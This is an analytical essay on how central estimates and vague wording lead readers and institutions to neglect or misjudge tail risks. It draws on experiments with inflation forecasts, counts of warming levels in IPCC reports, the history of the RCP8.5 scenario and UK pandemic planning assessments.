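Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, report two experiments on how people respond to the probability of a frightening outcome. In the first, which Berger, Brown and colleagues (2010) describe in more detail in *The Five Neglects*, law students said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was one in 100,000 for some students and one in a million for others. When the description of the death was unemotional, students facing the larger risk offered more. When it was gruesome, the tenfold difference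 in risk had no effect on their offers. In the second experiment, people demanded about the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to accept a certain one.

The arsenic experiment is more informative because it includes a plain description for comparison. The students could tell the two probabilities apart, but the gruesome wording stopped them from using the difference. The equal payments don't show which group was wrong, since the students with the smaller risk may have offered too much or those with the larger risk too little.

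Governments can make the same mistake with far more money. At Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York, developers built homes and a school on a buried chemical dump, and in the 1970s the waste began to seep into people's houses. After months of alarming coverage, the federal government moved the residents out and spent huge sums cleaning up toxic sites. Berger and colleagues treat this as probability neglect, because no conclusive evidence ever showed lasting harm to the residents' health and the money could have reduced other risks much more. But officials could not have known that at the time, and taking a precaution is not always a mistake, even if the danger turns out to be small.

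*Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* argues that companies and governments also take excessive precautions, partly because they must respond to frightened individuals and partly because of their own tendency to overreact, which Patt and Zeckhauser named action bias. This bias is strongest when somebody can take credit for acting. So officials may get blamed for raising a false alarm when the public is calm and praised for an expensive response when it is frightened, even if the risk is the same.

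Berger and colleagues include both errors in a list of five. People may ignore how likely an outcome is (probability neglect) or how bad it would be (consequence neglect). They may misjudge the odds, for instance by relying on how easily examples come to mind (statistical neglect). They may overlook a good remedy, as homeowners on flood plains did when they thought only of technological protection and forgot about insurance and warning systems. Or they may ignore a danger to other people (external risk neglect).

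Probability neglect is most likely for risks that stir strong emotions, and consequence neglect for risks that people have never experienced and find hard to picture. The standard example of consequence neglect is an asteroid impact. Berger and colleagues put the odds of a very large one at between one in 50 million and one in 100 million a year, and think that the tiny number has distracted people from the size of the disaster. However, someone could use these conditions to explain any reaction afterwards, by calling a risk vivid if people overreacted and dull if they didn't. The conditions only yield a prediction if somebody rates how vivid the description is before anyone sees how readers respond.

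Sunstein sees vividness as both a remedy and a problem. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, an essay for the *New Republic*, he says that people are far more likely to protect themselves when someone reminds them of real cases in which things went wrong. But his own experiments suggest that readers who notice the worst case because it is horrible may no longer care whether its chance is 1% or 10%, which planners need to know.

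The National Research Council says that people underprepare for rare events that haven't happened lately and overreact to those that have, so one storm can turn a town from complacent to frightened even though the long-run risk hasn't changed. Berger and colleagues say that people who know a risk well tend to ignore new evidence about it, and that communities used to flooding may fail to notice that new building upstream has made floods more likely. But they expect people to revise their beliefs too much after a first-time disaster.

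People who have read an assessment properly may still take a tail risk if others will bear much of the loss. Around St Louis, communities on the river build levees that protect their own land and push the water onto their neighbours, who then build levees too. They can do this while fully aware of the flood risk. In one version of Gennaioli and colleagues' model, the banks see every outcome while the buyers of their claims overlook the possibility of a recession. If the gains in good times are large enough, a bank still puts all its money into the risky project and sells as many supposedly safe claims as it can, because the buyers will take much of the loss. The way to detect this is to make the bank pay for the buyers' losses without giving it any new information. If it then sells fewer claims, it already knew about the tail.

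## Experiments on how people read forecasts, ranges and worst cases

Many of the largest experiments on how people read uncertain forecasts come from central banks. They publish inflation forecasts that often turn out wrong and need the public to believe the next one anyway, so they want to know whether admitting the uncertainty helps. As a result, most of the evidence concerns ordinary ranges around a forecast, and very little concerns disasters. It is still relevant to crowding out because it shows how readers use a central estimate and what changes when more information is added to it.

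### What people see in a single line

McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) report two experiments in *Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper. They wrote it after an outside review advised the Bank to drop its fan charts, which are forecast graphs with shaded bands around the central line that show how likely other outcomes are.

In the first experiment, 300 members of the British public and 75 experts each saw five inflation forecasts for an invented economy. The experts were economics PhD students, financial journalists, people who work in financial markets, and staff of central banks and international organisations. The formats included a single line, a fan chart, a line inside a 99% range, a box-and-whisker plot, a plot of nine forecasters' separate views, and a dial like a speedometer. Participants earned extra money for correct answers.

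About 80% of the public could find the most likely value in any of the formats, so the bands did not hide the central estimate. People found the single line easiest to understand, rating it 5.2 out of 7, and rated the fan chart 0.8 lower. But a single line contains no information about uncertainty. When asked how much uncertainty it showed, only half of the public said it had no such information, and the other half thought it showed little uncertainty. When asked how likely inflation was to fall within a certain range, more than three-quarters gave a probability, although the chart provided no basis for one. Readers who get only a central estimate seem to fill in the rest of the distribution themselves, and they tend to make it narrow.

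With a fan chart, about half of the public chose the right probability, compared with 42% for the box-and-whisker plot and 17% for the 99% range. McMahon and colleagues report this as a gain of 50 percentage points over the single line, which is too generous. Their scoring gave almost nobody credit for the single line, not even the experts, nearly all of whom had correctly answered that it did not contain the probability. It is also worth remembering that half of the public got the answer wrong with the fan chart in front of them, whereas about 80% of the experts got it right. (The speedometer did slightly better than the fan chart on the public's overall accuracy, but people disliked it.)

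### When the forecast turns out wrong

The second experiment followed people through a forecasting failure. It probably had about 800 participants. The paper's abstract mentions 1,600, but each person went through the experiment twice and the analysis has 1,598 observations.

Participants first saw twelve years of inflation in an invented economy, together with the central bank's past forecasts, and gave their own forecasts for the next three years. Then they saw the bank's forecast, either as a single line or as a fan chart with a 70% or 90% band. Next they learned what inflation had been in the first of the three years, which differed from the bank's forecast by an amount that varied at random from person to person. Finally, the bank revised its forecast. Participants could change their own forecasts at every stage and earned more for accuracy.

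McMahon and colleagues measured how far each person's forecast for the third year was from the bank's. At the start, 65% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the bank's. The share rose to 90% when people saw the bank's forecast, fell back to 65% after they saw the error, and recovered to 84% after the revision.

At first, the single line was more persuasive, leaving people 0.03 percentage points closer to the bank's forecast than the fan chart did. After the error, the result depended on the error's direction. If inflation had moved away from the bank's third-year forecast, which the paper calls an unlucky error, people with fan charts stayed 0.05 points closer to the bank. The gap was 0.12 points for large unlucky errors and 0.25 for those that were also upwards. McMahon and colleagues compare the fan chart to an insurance policy, which has a small certain cost and a large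 benefit when things go badly.

The comparison to insurance is a good one, but the fan chart looks less worthwhile than the paper suggests. Averaged over all the errors in the experiment, its advantage was about 0.01 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When the error moved inflation towards the bank's forecast, the fan chart may have done slightly worse. After the bank revised its forecast, there was no significant difference, although the paper's conclusion says that the benefit persisted. The fan chart's value as insurance therefore depends on how often large unlucky errors happen, which the researchers set in this experiment.

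They also asked everyone for a lower and an upper bound that would "almost certainly include the true value". Between 65% and 75% of people gave a range narrower than 1.25 points, the interquartile range of past inflation. Because the interquartile range holds only the middle half of outcomes, ranges this narrow would miss the true value about half the time if inflation varied as much as it had in the past.

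Fan charts with a 90% band widened the average range people reported by about 0.12 points, from roughly 1.0 to 1.1. The 70% band made almost no difference. For a bell curve with an interquartile range of 1.25 points, a 90% band would be about 3 points wide, so people reported a range about a third as wide as the band they saw. The payment rule may explain part of this, because a narrower range earned more if it was right.

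People were already overconfident before they saw the bank's forecast. Their ranges were narrow from the start and became only a little narrower afterwards. Some of that narrowing came from people who had at first accepted a range of 1.4 points that the questionnaire had filled in for them. The public's neglect of unlikely outcomes therefore seems to be mostly an existing habit, which a central estimate makes slightly worse.

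### An experiment that favours the single figure

Rholes and Petersen (2020) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, which a journal published the following year. In a laboratory at Simon Fraser University in Canada, 245 participants forecast inflation in a simulated economy over two rounds of 30 periods. Some worked in groups of seven, whose median forecast helped determine inflation, while others each had an economy to themselves. The computerised central bank published either nothing, a point forecast, or a point forecast with a band that would contain the outcome about two-thirds of the time.

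Rholes and Petersen counted a person as finding the bank credible if their forecast came within 0.05 percentage points of the bank's. For forecasts one period ahead, adding the band reduced the share who did so from 36% to 23% among people on their own and from 41% to 34% in groups, though the drop in groups was only weakly significant. The band also made people's forecasts slightly less accurate in groups.

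McMahon and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to timing. They argue that earlier studies detected the immediate drawback of showing uncertainty and missed the benefit that comes after a forecast error. But people in the Canadian laboratory saw the bank's forecasts miss repeatedly, for up to 60 periods, and still did better on average with the point forecast. The size of the errors seems a more likely explanation. Most of the shocks in the laboratory were ordinary, and the fan chart had no clear advantage in the British experiment either when all the errors were averaged. A benefit that appears only after large, unlucky errors would be hard to see in an average over 30 periods.

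Part of the drop in credibility may reflect comprehension, because someone who understands that inflation could land anywhere in a band has less reason to copy its exact midpoint. Rholes and Petersen also tried a looser definition of credibility, which only required a forecast to fall inside the band. In groups, 99% of forecasts met it, but nearly as many would have met it when the bank showed no band, so this measure cannot show whether the band affected credibility.

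Their data provide a good argument for the band, although they treat it as a drawback. Participants also predicted how large their errors would be. Groups that saw only the point forecast expected to be off by 0.17 points for the next period and were actually off by 0.31. Groups that also saw the band expected to be off by 0.30 and were off by 0.34. Their forecasts were slightly worse, but they predicted the size of their errors much more accurately. Anyone deciding how much money or equipment to hold in reserve would probably prefer to have the band.

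People do not always stop listening to a forecaster that makes mistakes, and where they keep listening, the forecaster has no loss of audience to guard against. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen (2020), in *Coordinating expectations through central bank projections*, ran a similar experiment with 168 students. After the bank made errors, the students relied less on its interest-rate forecasts and on inflation and output forecasts that assumed people would simply extrapolate from the past. Errors had no such effect on inflation and output forecasts that assumed people would use all the available information.

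### The nearest test of crowding out

Kostyshyna and Petersen (2023), in *Communicating Inflation Uncertainty and Household Expectations*, measured how an official figure affects the probability people give to extreme outcomes. They did not test a tail scenario with and without a headline figure.

About 5,000 Canadian household shoppers answered a survey in April and May 2020. They divided 100 percentage points of probability among ten outcomes, from deflation of more than 12% to inflation of more than 12%. The average respondent expected inflation of 7% to 8% when it was actually 1.9%, and respondents put about half of their probability on inflation above 4%.

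The researchers then assigned everyone at random to one of eight groups. Seven groups each read a different true statement about inflation, and the control group read nothing. One statement gave the Bank of Canada's forecast of around 2% over the next year. Another gave the same forecast and added that there was a 90% chance of inflation between 1.4% and 2.6%. Similar pairs covered the Bank's inflation target and the average forecast of professional economists, and the seventh statement gave past inflation. Everyone then answered the probability question again.

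The table shows, in percentage points, how the statements changed the probability that people gave to inflation above 12%. The first two columns of figures compare each group with the control group. The last column is a separate estimate of the effect of adding the range, so it does not exactly match the difference between the first two.

| Statement | Figure alone | Figure with range | Effect of adding the range |
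|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's target | −2.0 (not significant) | −4.0 | −3.1 |
| Bank's forecast | −5.3 | −4.9 | −0.9 (not significant) |
| Professional forecast | −5.0 | −6.7 | −3.1 |
| All three together | | | −2.4 |

A central estimate made people give less weight to an extreme outcome. Adding a range reduced that weight further when the estimate was the target or the professional forecast, and made no detectable difference when it was the Bank's own forecast.

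Readers were right to find these ranges reassuring, because a statement that inflation will probably be between 1.4% and 2.6% is further evidence against inflation of 12%. Such a range describes how far ordinary outcomes might spread and leaves out what a bad one would look like. Adding it to a headline figure discloses some uncertainty, but authors should not expect it to make readers take the tail more seriously.

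The respondents had started with far too much probability on extreme inflation, and the Bank had given them a good reason to lower it. After reading its forecast with the range, they still put roughly a third of their probability on inflation above 4%, so it would be a stretch to call the result neglect of the tail.

The 90% range of 1.4% to 2.6% was itself a poor forecast, since inflation a year later was 3.5%. A bell curve fitted to that range puts the chance of inflation that high at about one in 50,000. A reader who took the range literally would have been less prepared for that outcome than one who partly ignored it.

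Most of the effects had faded six months later, when about two-thirds of the participants answered a second survey. The Bank's forecast no longer had a significant effect on the probability they gave to extreme inflation. People who had seen the Bank's point forecast without a range still expected inflation about 0.6 points lower than the control group did. Seeing a range rather than only a figure raised expected inflation by about a point among the least educated and lowered it by about 1.2 points among the more educated.

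The study also shows how far stated plans can differ from behaviour. In the 2023 version, a range weakened the link between the inflation people expected and the spending they planned, which Kostyshyna and Petersen called a concrete downside of communicating uncertainty. They then matched the survey to records of what the households bought. *The Effect of Inflation Uncertainty on Household Expectations and Spending* (Kostyshyna and Petersen, 2024) reports that households given a figure with a range spent 3% more on non-durable goods and 9% more on durable goods than households given the figure alone. Kostyshyna and Petersen now describe the range as a benefit. The durable-goods result is less reliable, because about 95% of the recorded spending was on non-durables, mainly food and drink.

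### Adding a worst case

Sea level is one of the few subjects on which researchers have tested an explicit worst case against a central estimate. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues gave predictions of sea-level rise to a representative national sample of Americans (*Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions*, 2019). The control group read only the most likely rise. Some of the others read about a worst case, and some read about both a best and a worst case.

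Giving both cases increased people's trust in the scientists and their acceptance of the message, but giving only the worst case did not. The benefit of giving both weakened when the text also acknowledged that storm surges would cause further damage that nobody could predict, according to *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, a Springer Nature Communities post about the study. At least one of these effects was modest, a difference of 4.9 percentage points from the control group. The pattern held across education levels and political parties.

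In Stanford News (2019), Howe suggested that scientists could emphasise uncertainty with predictable bounds and avoid overwhelming the public with uncertainty that no one can quantify. That may help keep the public's trust, but it is risky when writing about disasters. Storm surges could cause some of the worst damage from sea-level rise, and a writer who left them out to protect trust in the message would be omitting part of the tail. The experiment measured trust and acceptance, not whether people remembered the worst case or would have prepared for it.

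A scenario can change what people expect even when it is labelled hypothetical. Bui and Hayo, in *Inflation Expectations of the General Public under Supply Constraints*, told a representative sample of German adults about the supply bottlenecks of 2022, then gave each person one of three hypothetical scenarios for 2025. People who read either of the two scenarios involving shortages were more likely to revise their inflation expectations. This counts against the idea that readers ignore anything outside the baseline. But a planner who intended the scenario as a stress test would not have wanted it to change readers' forecasts.

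Scenarios can also make decisions worse. Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal found this in their 2019 paper, *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand forecasts and production decisions*, which studied people who had to forecast demand for a product and decide how much to make. These were routine business decisions, in which the most likely outcome usually deserves most of the attention. The finding shows that extra scenarios can do harm when the central estimate is a good guide, but it may not carry over to rare disasters.

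### How likely is "unlikely"?

Many risk assessments describe tail scenarios in words, and readers do not interpret those words as intended. In IPCC reports, "very unlikely" means a probability of 10% or less. David Budescu, Han-Hui Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries, reading in 17 languages, what probabilities they thought such statements conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but matched the IPCC's meaning more closely when the numerical range appeared next to the words.

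This error makes a disaster described as "very unlikely" seem more probable than the authors mean, and a baseline described as "very likely" seem less certain. If crowding out happens in documents that use these words, it is probably not because readers take "unlikely" to mean "impossible".

People also assign a higher probability to the same phrase when it refers to a more serious outcome, as Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in *Communicating environmental risks* (2011). Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert offered one possible reason in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006). They argued that when a doctor says a patient will "possibly" go deaf, the patient suspects the doctor of softening bad news and assumes the real chance is higher. Readers might suspect the same of a company that describes the risk from its own product as "low", and a number would be less open to that suspicion.

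These studies measured what probability people read into a phrase, but not what they would do about it. Someone can take "very unlikely" to mean 30% and still leave the scenario out of the plan.

### Who took part

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, while the readers of a national risk assessment or a company's risk report are mostly officials, executives and specialists. The 75 experts in the British chart study are the closest substitute. They were much better than the public at recognising that a single line does not show uncertainty, so professional readers may be less likely to overlook the uncertainty around a central estimate. But that group included PhD students, and they only read charts, without having to choose between spending on the expected outcome and on a disaster.

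Few of the experiments involved a consequential decision. The Canadian shopping records are the best evidence of behaviour, and they cover groceries and household goods. The arsenic and electric-shock experiments that Sunstein and Zeckhauser reported asked people to put a price on a small chance of harm, but the harm would have fallen on one person. None of the experiments described here tested officials on a rare catastrophe, and none used a text about AI risks.

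The inflation studies also used mostly symmetrical ranges, with good and bad surprises about equally likely. A 90% band leaves out the 5% of outcomes at each end, which is where a tail scenario would be. The British researchers wrote questions about charts that show a baseline and a separate scenario, including one on whether readers understand that the baseline could still occur if the event behind the scenario happened. The published paper leaves out the results of those questions, which would bear more directly on crowding out than anything it includes.

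## Which warming levels climate assessments write about

A central estimate can crowd out a severe outcome only if the document mentions that outcome. IPCC reports are fairly easy to check for such mentions, because many of the outcomes are degrees of warming, which a computer can count. In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) extracted the text of the IPCC's fifth assessment (2013 and 2014) and the special reports that followed it, then searched for every temperature in the form "X °C".

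Jehn and colleagues compared the counts with a curve from a 2015 book by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman. The curve shows how likely each level of warming is if carbon dioxide reaches a given concentration. They focused on the curve for 700 parts per million (ppm); the actual concentration at the time was a little over 410 ppm. On the 700 ppm curve, warming of 3 °C or more has a probability of about two-thirds, but it accounted for just over 10% of the mentions. Warming of 6 °C or more has a 10% probability and accounted for under 1%. More than half of all mentions were of 1.5 °C.

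Four of the five researchers repeated the exercise in 2022 on every IPCC report published by that April, which together contained about 11,000 mentions of temperatures. In the first four assessments, the mentions were split about evenly between levels above and below 2 °C. In the fifth, mentions shifted sharply towards 2 °C, and in the sixth only 14% were above it. Little of this shift comes from the special report on 1.5 °C that governments requested at the Paris climate conference in 2015. Without that report, the share of mentions at 1.5 °C in the sixth assessment falls only from 49% to 45%.

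Many mentions of the higher temperatures did not refer to global warming. In 2021 the researchers checked the mentions between 5 °C and 10 °C and found that the share referring to a change in the global average ranged from 57% for 7 °C to zero for 10 °C. Most of these genuine mentions concerned warming since the last ice age or possible values of climate sensitivity. In the fifth assessment's volume on impacts, 8 °C appears three times, once in a passage on the best temperature for salmon. For the follow-up, the researchers checked random samples of 60 mentions per temperature. About 70% to 90% were genuine up to 4 °C, and 10% to 40% above that. If the same rates apply to the first count, the true share for 6 °C and above was probably no more than about 0.5%.

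### What the counts can show

These numbers are poor evidence that a central estimate displaced the tail, because 3 °C, the most likely value on the 700 ppm curve, received less than 3% of the mentions. The most mentioned temperatures, 1.5 °C and 2 °C, are the goals governments adopted in Paris. Jehn and colleagues think the most obvious explanation is that researchers were meeting policymakers' demands, though they also mention the IPCC's consensus procedures and scientists' fear of seeming dramatic.

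Critics of the study even doubt that the counts measure neglect. A chapter on how to meet the 1.5 °C goal will mention 1.5 °C often, and it has no reason to mention 4 °C in proportion to its probability. The check for false positives doesn't catch this, because these mentions do refer to global temperature. One critic suggested counting how many mentions of low warming levels appear near phrases such as "Paris Agreement" or "policy targets", which would be a better test.

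The search also misses passages that refer to severe warming by the name of an emissions scenario. Studies of climate impacts often compare a very low emissions scenario with a very high one called RCP8.5. The fifth assessment's best estimate for RCP8.5 was 4.3 °C of warming by the end of the century. A passage about crop yields "under RCP8.5" therefore describes a world more than 4 °C warmer, but the search doesn't count it as a mention of 4 °C. Critics found comparisons between very low and very high scenarios in the fifth assessment's coverage of sea level, food, floods, fires and the loss of species.

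The researchers had also counted mentions of scenario names. Between the fifth and sixth assessments, mentions of the highest and lowest scenarios each rose by about 10%, while mentions of RCP6.0, one of the two in between, fell. So both sides may be right. Policy chapters concentrate on the targets and impact studies on an extreme, and the middle outcomes, where the world is probably heading, get less attention than either. One of the researchers later said the gap was mainly between 2 °C and 3.5 °C, a much more modest claim than saying scientists neglect catastrophe.

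The probabilities in the comparison are also open to question, because the curve gives the chance of 6 °C if the concentration reaches 700 ppm, but not the chance of reaching 700 ppm. Jehn and colleagues call their result relatively insensitive to the concentration, but they also report that mentions and probabilities overlap at around 450 ppm, or at 550 ppm without the special report on 1.5 °C. They expected 550 ppm if governments carried out all their stated policies. On that assumption, and without the special report, the gap between mentions and probabilities is much smaller.

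A 2021 forecast by Liu and Raftery, which allowed for uncertainty about emissions, had a median of 2.8 °C of warming for 2100 and a 90% range from 2.1 °C to 3.9 °C. Those figures make it much less strange that the IPCC says little about 6 °C. But the forecast also put the chance of passing 2 °C above 95%, and warming above 2 °C received 14% of the mentions in the sixth assessment.

Jehn and colleagues cite a remark in the fifth assessment that quantitative estimates of the total impact of warming above 3 °C were rare. This is perhaps the best evidence of a real gap, and it doesn't depend on a word count.

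### Who wrote about the collapse of an ice sheet

Patt (1997), in *Assessing Extreme Outcomes*, avoided some of these problems by following a single possible disaster. In 1978 the glaciologist J. H. Mercer argued in *Nature* that global warming could destroy the floating ice shelves that hold back the West Antarctic ice sheet, which could then collapse quickly and raise sea levels by about five metres. By 1997 most of the evidence was against a collapse in the next hundred years, and the glaciologist Charles Bentley put the chance at around 0.1% over a century or two. Scientists kept publishing on the subject in leading journals, so a lack of research could not explain why an assessment left it out.

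Patt collected 38 climate assessments from 1981 to 1997 and sorted them by purpose. Consensus bodies, such as the IPCC, bring volunteers together to agree on a text. Advisers, such as the staff of the US Department of Energy, are paid to inform a client. Advocates, such as Greenpeace, want to persuade outsiders. He recorded how each assessment treated the collapse, counting a discussion as detailed only if it gave a balanced account of the theory and its likelihood.

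| Who wrote the assessment | No mention | Limited | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus bodies | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Advisers | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Advocates | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Patt's explanation is that all these writers know people misjudge tiny probabilities. Advisers spend pages correcting the misjudgement, while advocates on either side exploit it by mentioning the risk briefly, in a way that makes it seem larger or more far-fetched. Consensus panels leave the risk out because their members can't agree on how to describe it and fear that a controversy over it would damage the rest of their report.

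The differences remained in Patt's regressions after he allowed for the year and length of each assessment, although 38 documents is a small sample. He did not allow for subject, which seems a more serious weakness. Five of the advisers' nine detailed discussions were in reports with "sea level" in the title, which readers would expect to discuss the ice sheet. Without the sea-level reports, 8 of 12 consensus assessments and 5 of 12 from advisers omit the collapse. Timing also matters, since from 1989 onwards 6 of 8 consensus assessments and 4 of 7 from advisers left it out. The contrast is still in the direction Patt predicted, but it is much smaller than in the full table.

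Patt also says that one of the IPCC volumes in his sample dealt almost exclusively with the implications of the most likely outcome. This is closer to crowding out than anything in the temperature counts. But the volume did not discuss the collapse at all, so its readers had no tail scenario to overlook. Patt also did not test how readers of any of the assessments responded.

### "Cannot be excluded"

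Authors who include a severe outcome can still describe it too vaguely to be useful. In 2010 Robert Socolow, an engineering professor at Princeton, was drafting part of an American report on climate policy. He wanted to tell readers how likely it was that climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, was above 4.5 °C. In its 2007 assessment the IPCC had called a range of 2.0 °C to 4.5 °C "likely", which he took to mean a probability of 66%. Splitting the remaining 34% evenly between values above and below that range gives a 17% chance that sensitivity is above 4.5 °C. But the IPCC had written only that such values "cannot be excluded". Socolow (2011) wrote in *High-consequence outcomes and internal disagreements* that this sounded like a company describing a risk it didn't consider real.

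Socolow asked how the wording had come about and obtained an unpublished graph that Martin Manning, who had helped to lead the work, had drawn for the authors' discussions. The area above 4.5 °C was labeled both "17%" and "Cannot be excluded". Manning explained that some of the experts thought such values very unlikely, while others thought nobody could determine the upper end. Socolow then looked at eleven published probability curves from the same period. The chance of exceeding 4.5 °C was between 22% and 28% in four of them, between 3% and 9% in five, and 14% and 48% in the other two.

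The 17% figure is uncertain because it relies on the assumption that the leftover probability divides equally between the two ends of the range. Still, the published phrase hid a real disagreement among the authors. Socolow would have preferred them to write that some thought the probability was 17% and others thought it was 5%, and to explain why. Under the IPCC's own procedures, lead authors were already supposed to record scientifically valid views that they could not reconcile with the consensus.

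He also wanted vivid descriptions of the severe outcomes. To avoid the charge of scaremongering, he imagined a museum with two displays of the future side by side. Both would have the same amount of greenhouse gas in the air, but the climate would have responded mildly in one and severely in the other. A visitor would see the bad case without mistaking it for the expected one. Nobody appears to have tested this on IPCC readers, but it at least addresses both kinds of error.

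In a 2019 paper, Rowan Sutton, then director of climate science at the National Centre for Atmospheric Science, argued that the way the IPCC divides its work had left too little attention for outcomes that are unlikely but disastrous. According to the centre's summary of the paper, *Why climate science needs to learn from risk assessment*, the physical scientists in the IPCC's first working group have tended to concentrate on narrowing uncertainty and predicting what is likely, while a second group assesses the impacts. A risk assessment needs to consider likelihood and impact together. Sutton wanted the first group to cover the whole range of possible outcomes, partly through narrative "storylines". If he is right, the omissions result from how the IPCC assigns tasks, and it could correct them without changing anyone's psychology.

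### The worst case that became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 has the opposite history. Modellers published it in 2011 as the highest of four emissions scenarios. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) explain in *Factcheck*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, that it was meant to sit at roughly the 90th percentile of published scenarios that assumed no climate policy. That does not mean it had a 10% chance of being exceeded, because a collection of scenarios is not a random sample of possible futures. Global coal use had grown by nearly half in the previous ten years, so a century dominated by coal did not seem absurd.

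Detlef van Vuuren, who heads the committee that designs the scenarios, told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 was always meant as a "low-probability, high-risk scenario". Some researchers nevertheless called it "business as usual" in their papers, meaning what would happen without further action. They had turned a tail scenario into a baseline, as British planners did with their influenza pandemic. Emissions growth flattened, and emissions stayed closer to RCP4.5, a middle scenario. In 2017 two scientists calculated that RCP8.5 would require the world to burn five times as much coal by 2100, which they considered exceptionally unlikely.

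Jennifer Morris, an energy modeller at MIT, thinks RCP8.5 was easy to misunderstand partly because it came without a probability. In an interview in *The worst-case climate scenario is gone* (Harvey, 2026), she said that the IPCC and other scientists had been reluctant to say how likely each scenario was, which left users to decide for themselves.

In April 2026 the committee published seven new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) wrote that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and the recent trend in emissions. They described a scenario as plausible if it has a non-negligible likelihood of occurring.

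They also state that the new highest scenario, High, is not "business as usual", which should prevent a repeat of the worst misuse. But they again decline to give probabilities because, they say, scientists do not widely share the necessary judgements, and they acknowledge that the real future might lie outside the range of their scenarios. Declining to give probabilities is defensible for emissions that depend on political choices, though readers still have to guess how unlikely High is.

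On 16 May Donald Trump posted "GOOD RIDDANCE!" and claimed that the UN's top climate committee had just admitted its projections were wrong. The *New York Post* reported that the IPCC had quietly adjusted its scenarios, and the *Australian* said scientists had scrapped "apocalyptic forecasts". Four days later the IPCC replied that it had not written the paper and does not produce or own such scenarios. A writer at RealClimate pointed out that scientists had planned the new scenarios for years and that each round of modelling gets a new set.

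The political criticism had some basis. A White House order of May 2025 had called it misleading to present RCP8.5 as a likely outcome, and van Vuuren says much the same. But the critics were wrong to treat the end of a worst-case scenario as the failure of a forecast. People who had read for years that RCP8.5 was the expected future could easily make that mistake, so the earlier misuse of the scenario probably contributed to it.

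*The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) finds that SSP5-8.5 projects about 1.7 °C more warming than is now expected under current policies. It attributes around 0.7 °C of the gap to progress in reducing emissions, and the rest to that scenario never having been likely.

The reaction also left out the low end of the range. The committee could no longer design a plausible scenario that keeps warming below 1.5 °C throughout the century. In its most optimistic scenarios, temperatures rise above that level and come back down by about 2100.

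### Why the new High scenario could still pass 4 °C

The word "implausible" applied to a level of emissions, not a level of warming, because the same emissions can produce quite different temperatures. Under the High scenario, the world emits about 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100, half as much as under SSP5-8.5. Hausfather ran those emissions through 841 versions of a simple climate model, all consistent with past warming, and got median warming of 3.3 °C in 2100, with a 5% to 95% range of 2.6 °C to 4.4 °C.

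Hausfather does not give the chance of passing 4 °C by 2100 under the High scenario, but a lognormal curve fitted to his median and upper figure puts it at about 14%. The same method gives about 4% for the Medium scenario, in which governments keep their current policies, compared with his own figure of around 3%.

*New global emission scenarios*, a statement from van Vuuren's university, Utrecht, describes two ways warming could reach the upper part of the range. The climate may be more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the best estimate, so the same concentration causes more warming. Or warming may cause forests, soils and oceans to absorb less carbon, or to release some, so the same emissions lead to a higher concentration. Earlier rounds of modelling mostly did not show this second possibility, because every model used the same prescribed concentrations of carbon dioxide. In the new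 round, most models will start from emissions and calculate the concentrations themselves, which may widen the range of results.

The year 2100 is also an arbitrary place to stop. Emissions under High are still 55 billion tonnes a year then, so temperatures keep rising. Hausfather finds about a 60% chance that warming passes 4 °C by 2150 and a 20% chance that it passes 5 °C. Even under Medium, the chance of passing 4 °C rises to one in four by then. According to Utrecht University, the level of warming that scientists had previously projected for 2100 should be reached around 2150 under High.

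A reader could miss most of this in the paper that introduced the scenarios. Its temperature graph shades only the outcomes between the 33rd and 67th percentiles, so about two-thirds of the modelled outcomes lie outside the shading. Van Vuuren and colleagues also summarise the expected results for 2100 as running from around 1.5 °C to almost 3.5 °C, which covers the spread between scenarios but leaves out much of the uncertainty within each one. The IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a one-paragraph explainer from the consortium of groups that model future emissions, makes the high-end risk clearer. It reports that the highest scenario is now lower and, in the next sentence, that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100.

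## What inquiries found about pandemic planning

RCP8.5 had no probability attached, and many people treated it as a forecast. In early 2020 British ministers also had a worst case with no probability, but they made the opposite mistake and assumed it would not happen. The public inquiry into the pandemic has published many of the emails, minutes and testimony from those weeks, so readers can follow the worst case from one meeting to the next. The problem began years earlier, in the government's classified risk assessments.

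### How 200 deaths became a ceiling

The three assessments before the pandemic used only two worst cases for infectious disease. Hallett gives the figures below, where "casualties" means people harmed but not killed.

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic, deaths | Other new disease, deaths | Other new disease, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
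| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

The influenza and other-disease figures are not directly comparable. The influenza scenario left out countermeasures because officials thought their effect too hard to predict, while the 2019 scenario for other diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. Part of the 4,000-fold gap between the figures therefore came from these assumptions rather than the diseases.

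Because the second figure was modelled on SARS, it became the upper limit for planning. SARS had killed fewer than 1,000 people worldwide, and a disease on that scale calls for a small, expert tracing service, which is what Britain had. At a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), its lead counsel, Hugo Keith, described a system that could not really expand beyond 10 or 20 initial cases and 500 or 600 contacts. An outbreak larger than the scenario would exceed the capacity to contain it, and the assessment gave nobody a reason to expand that capacity.

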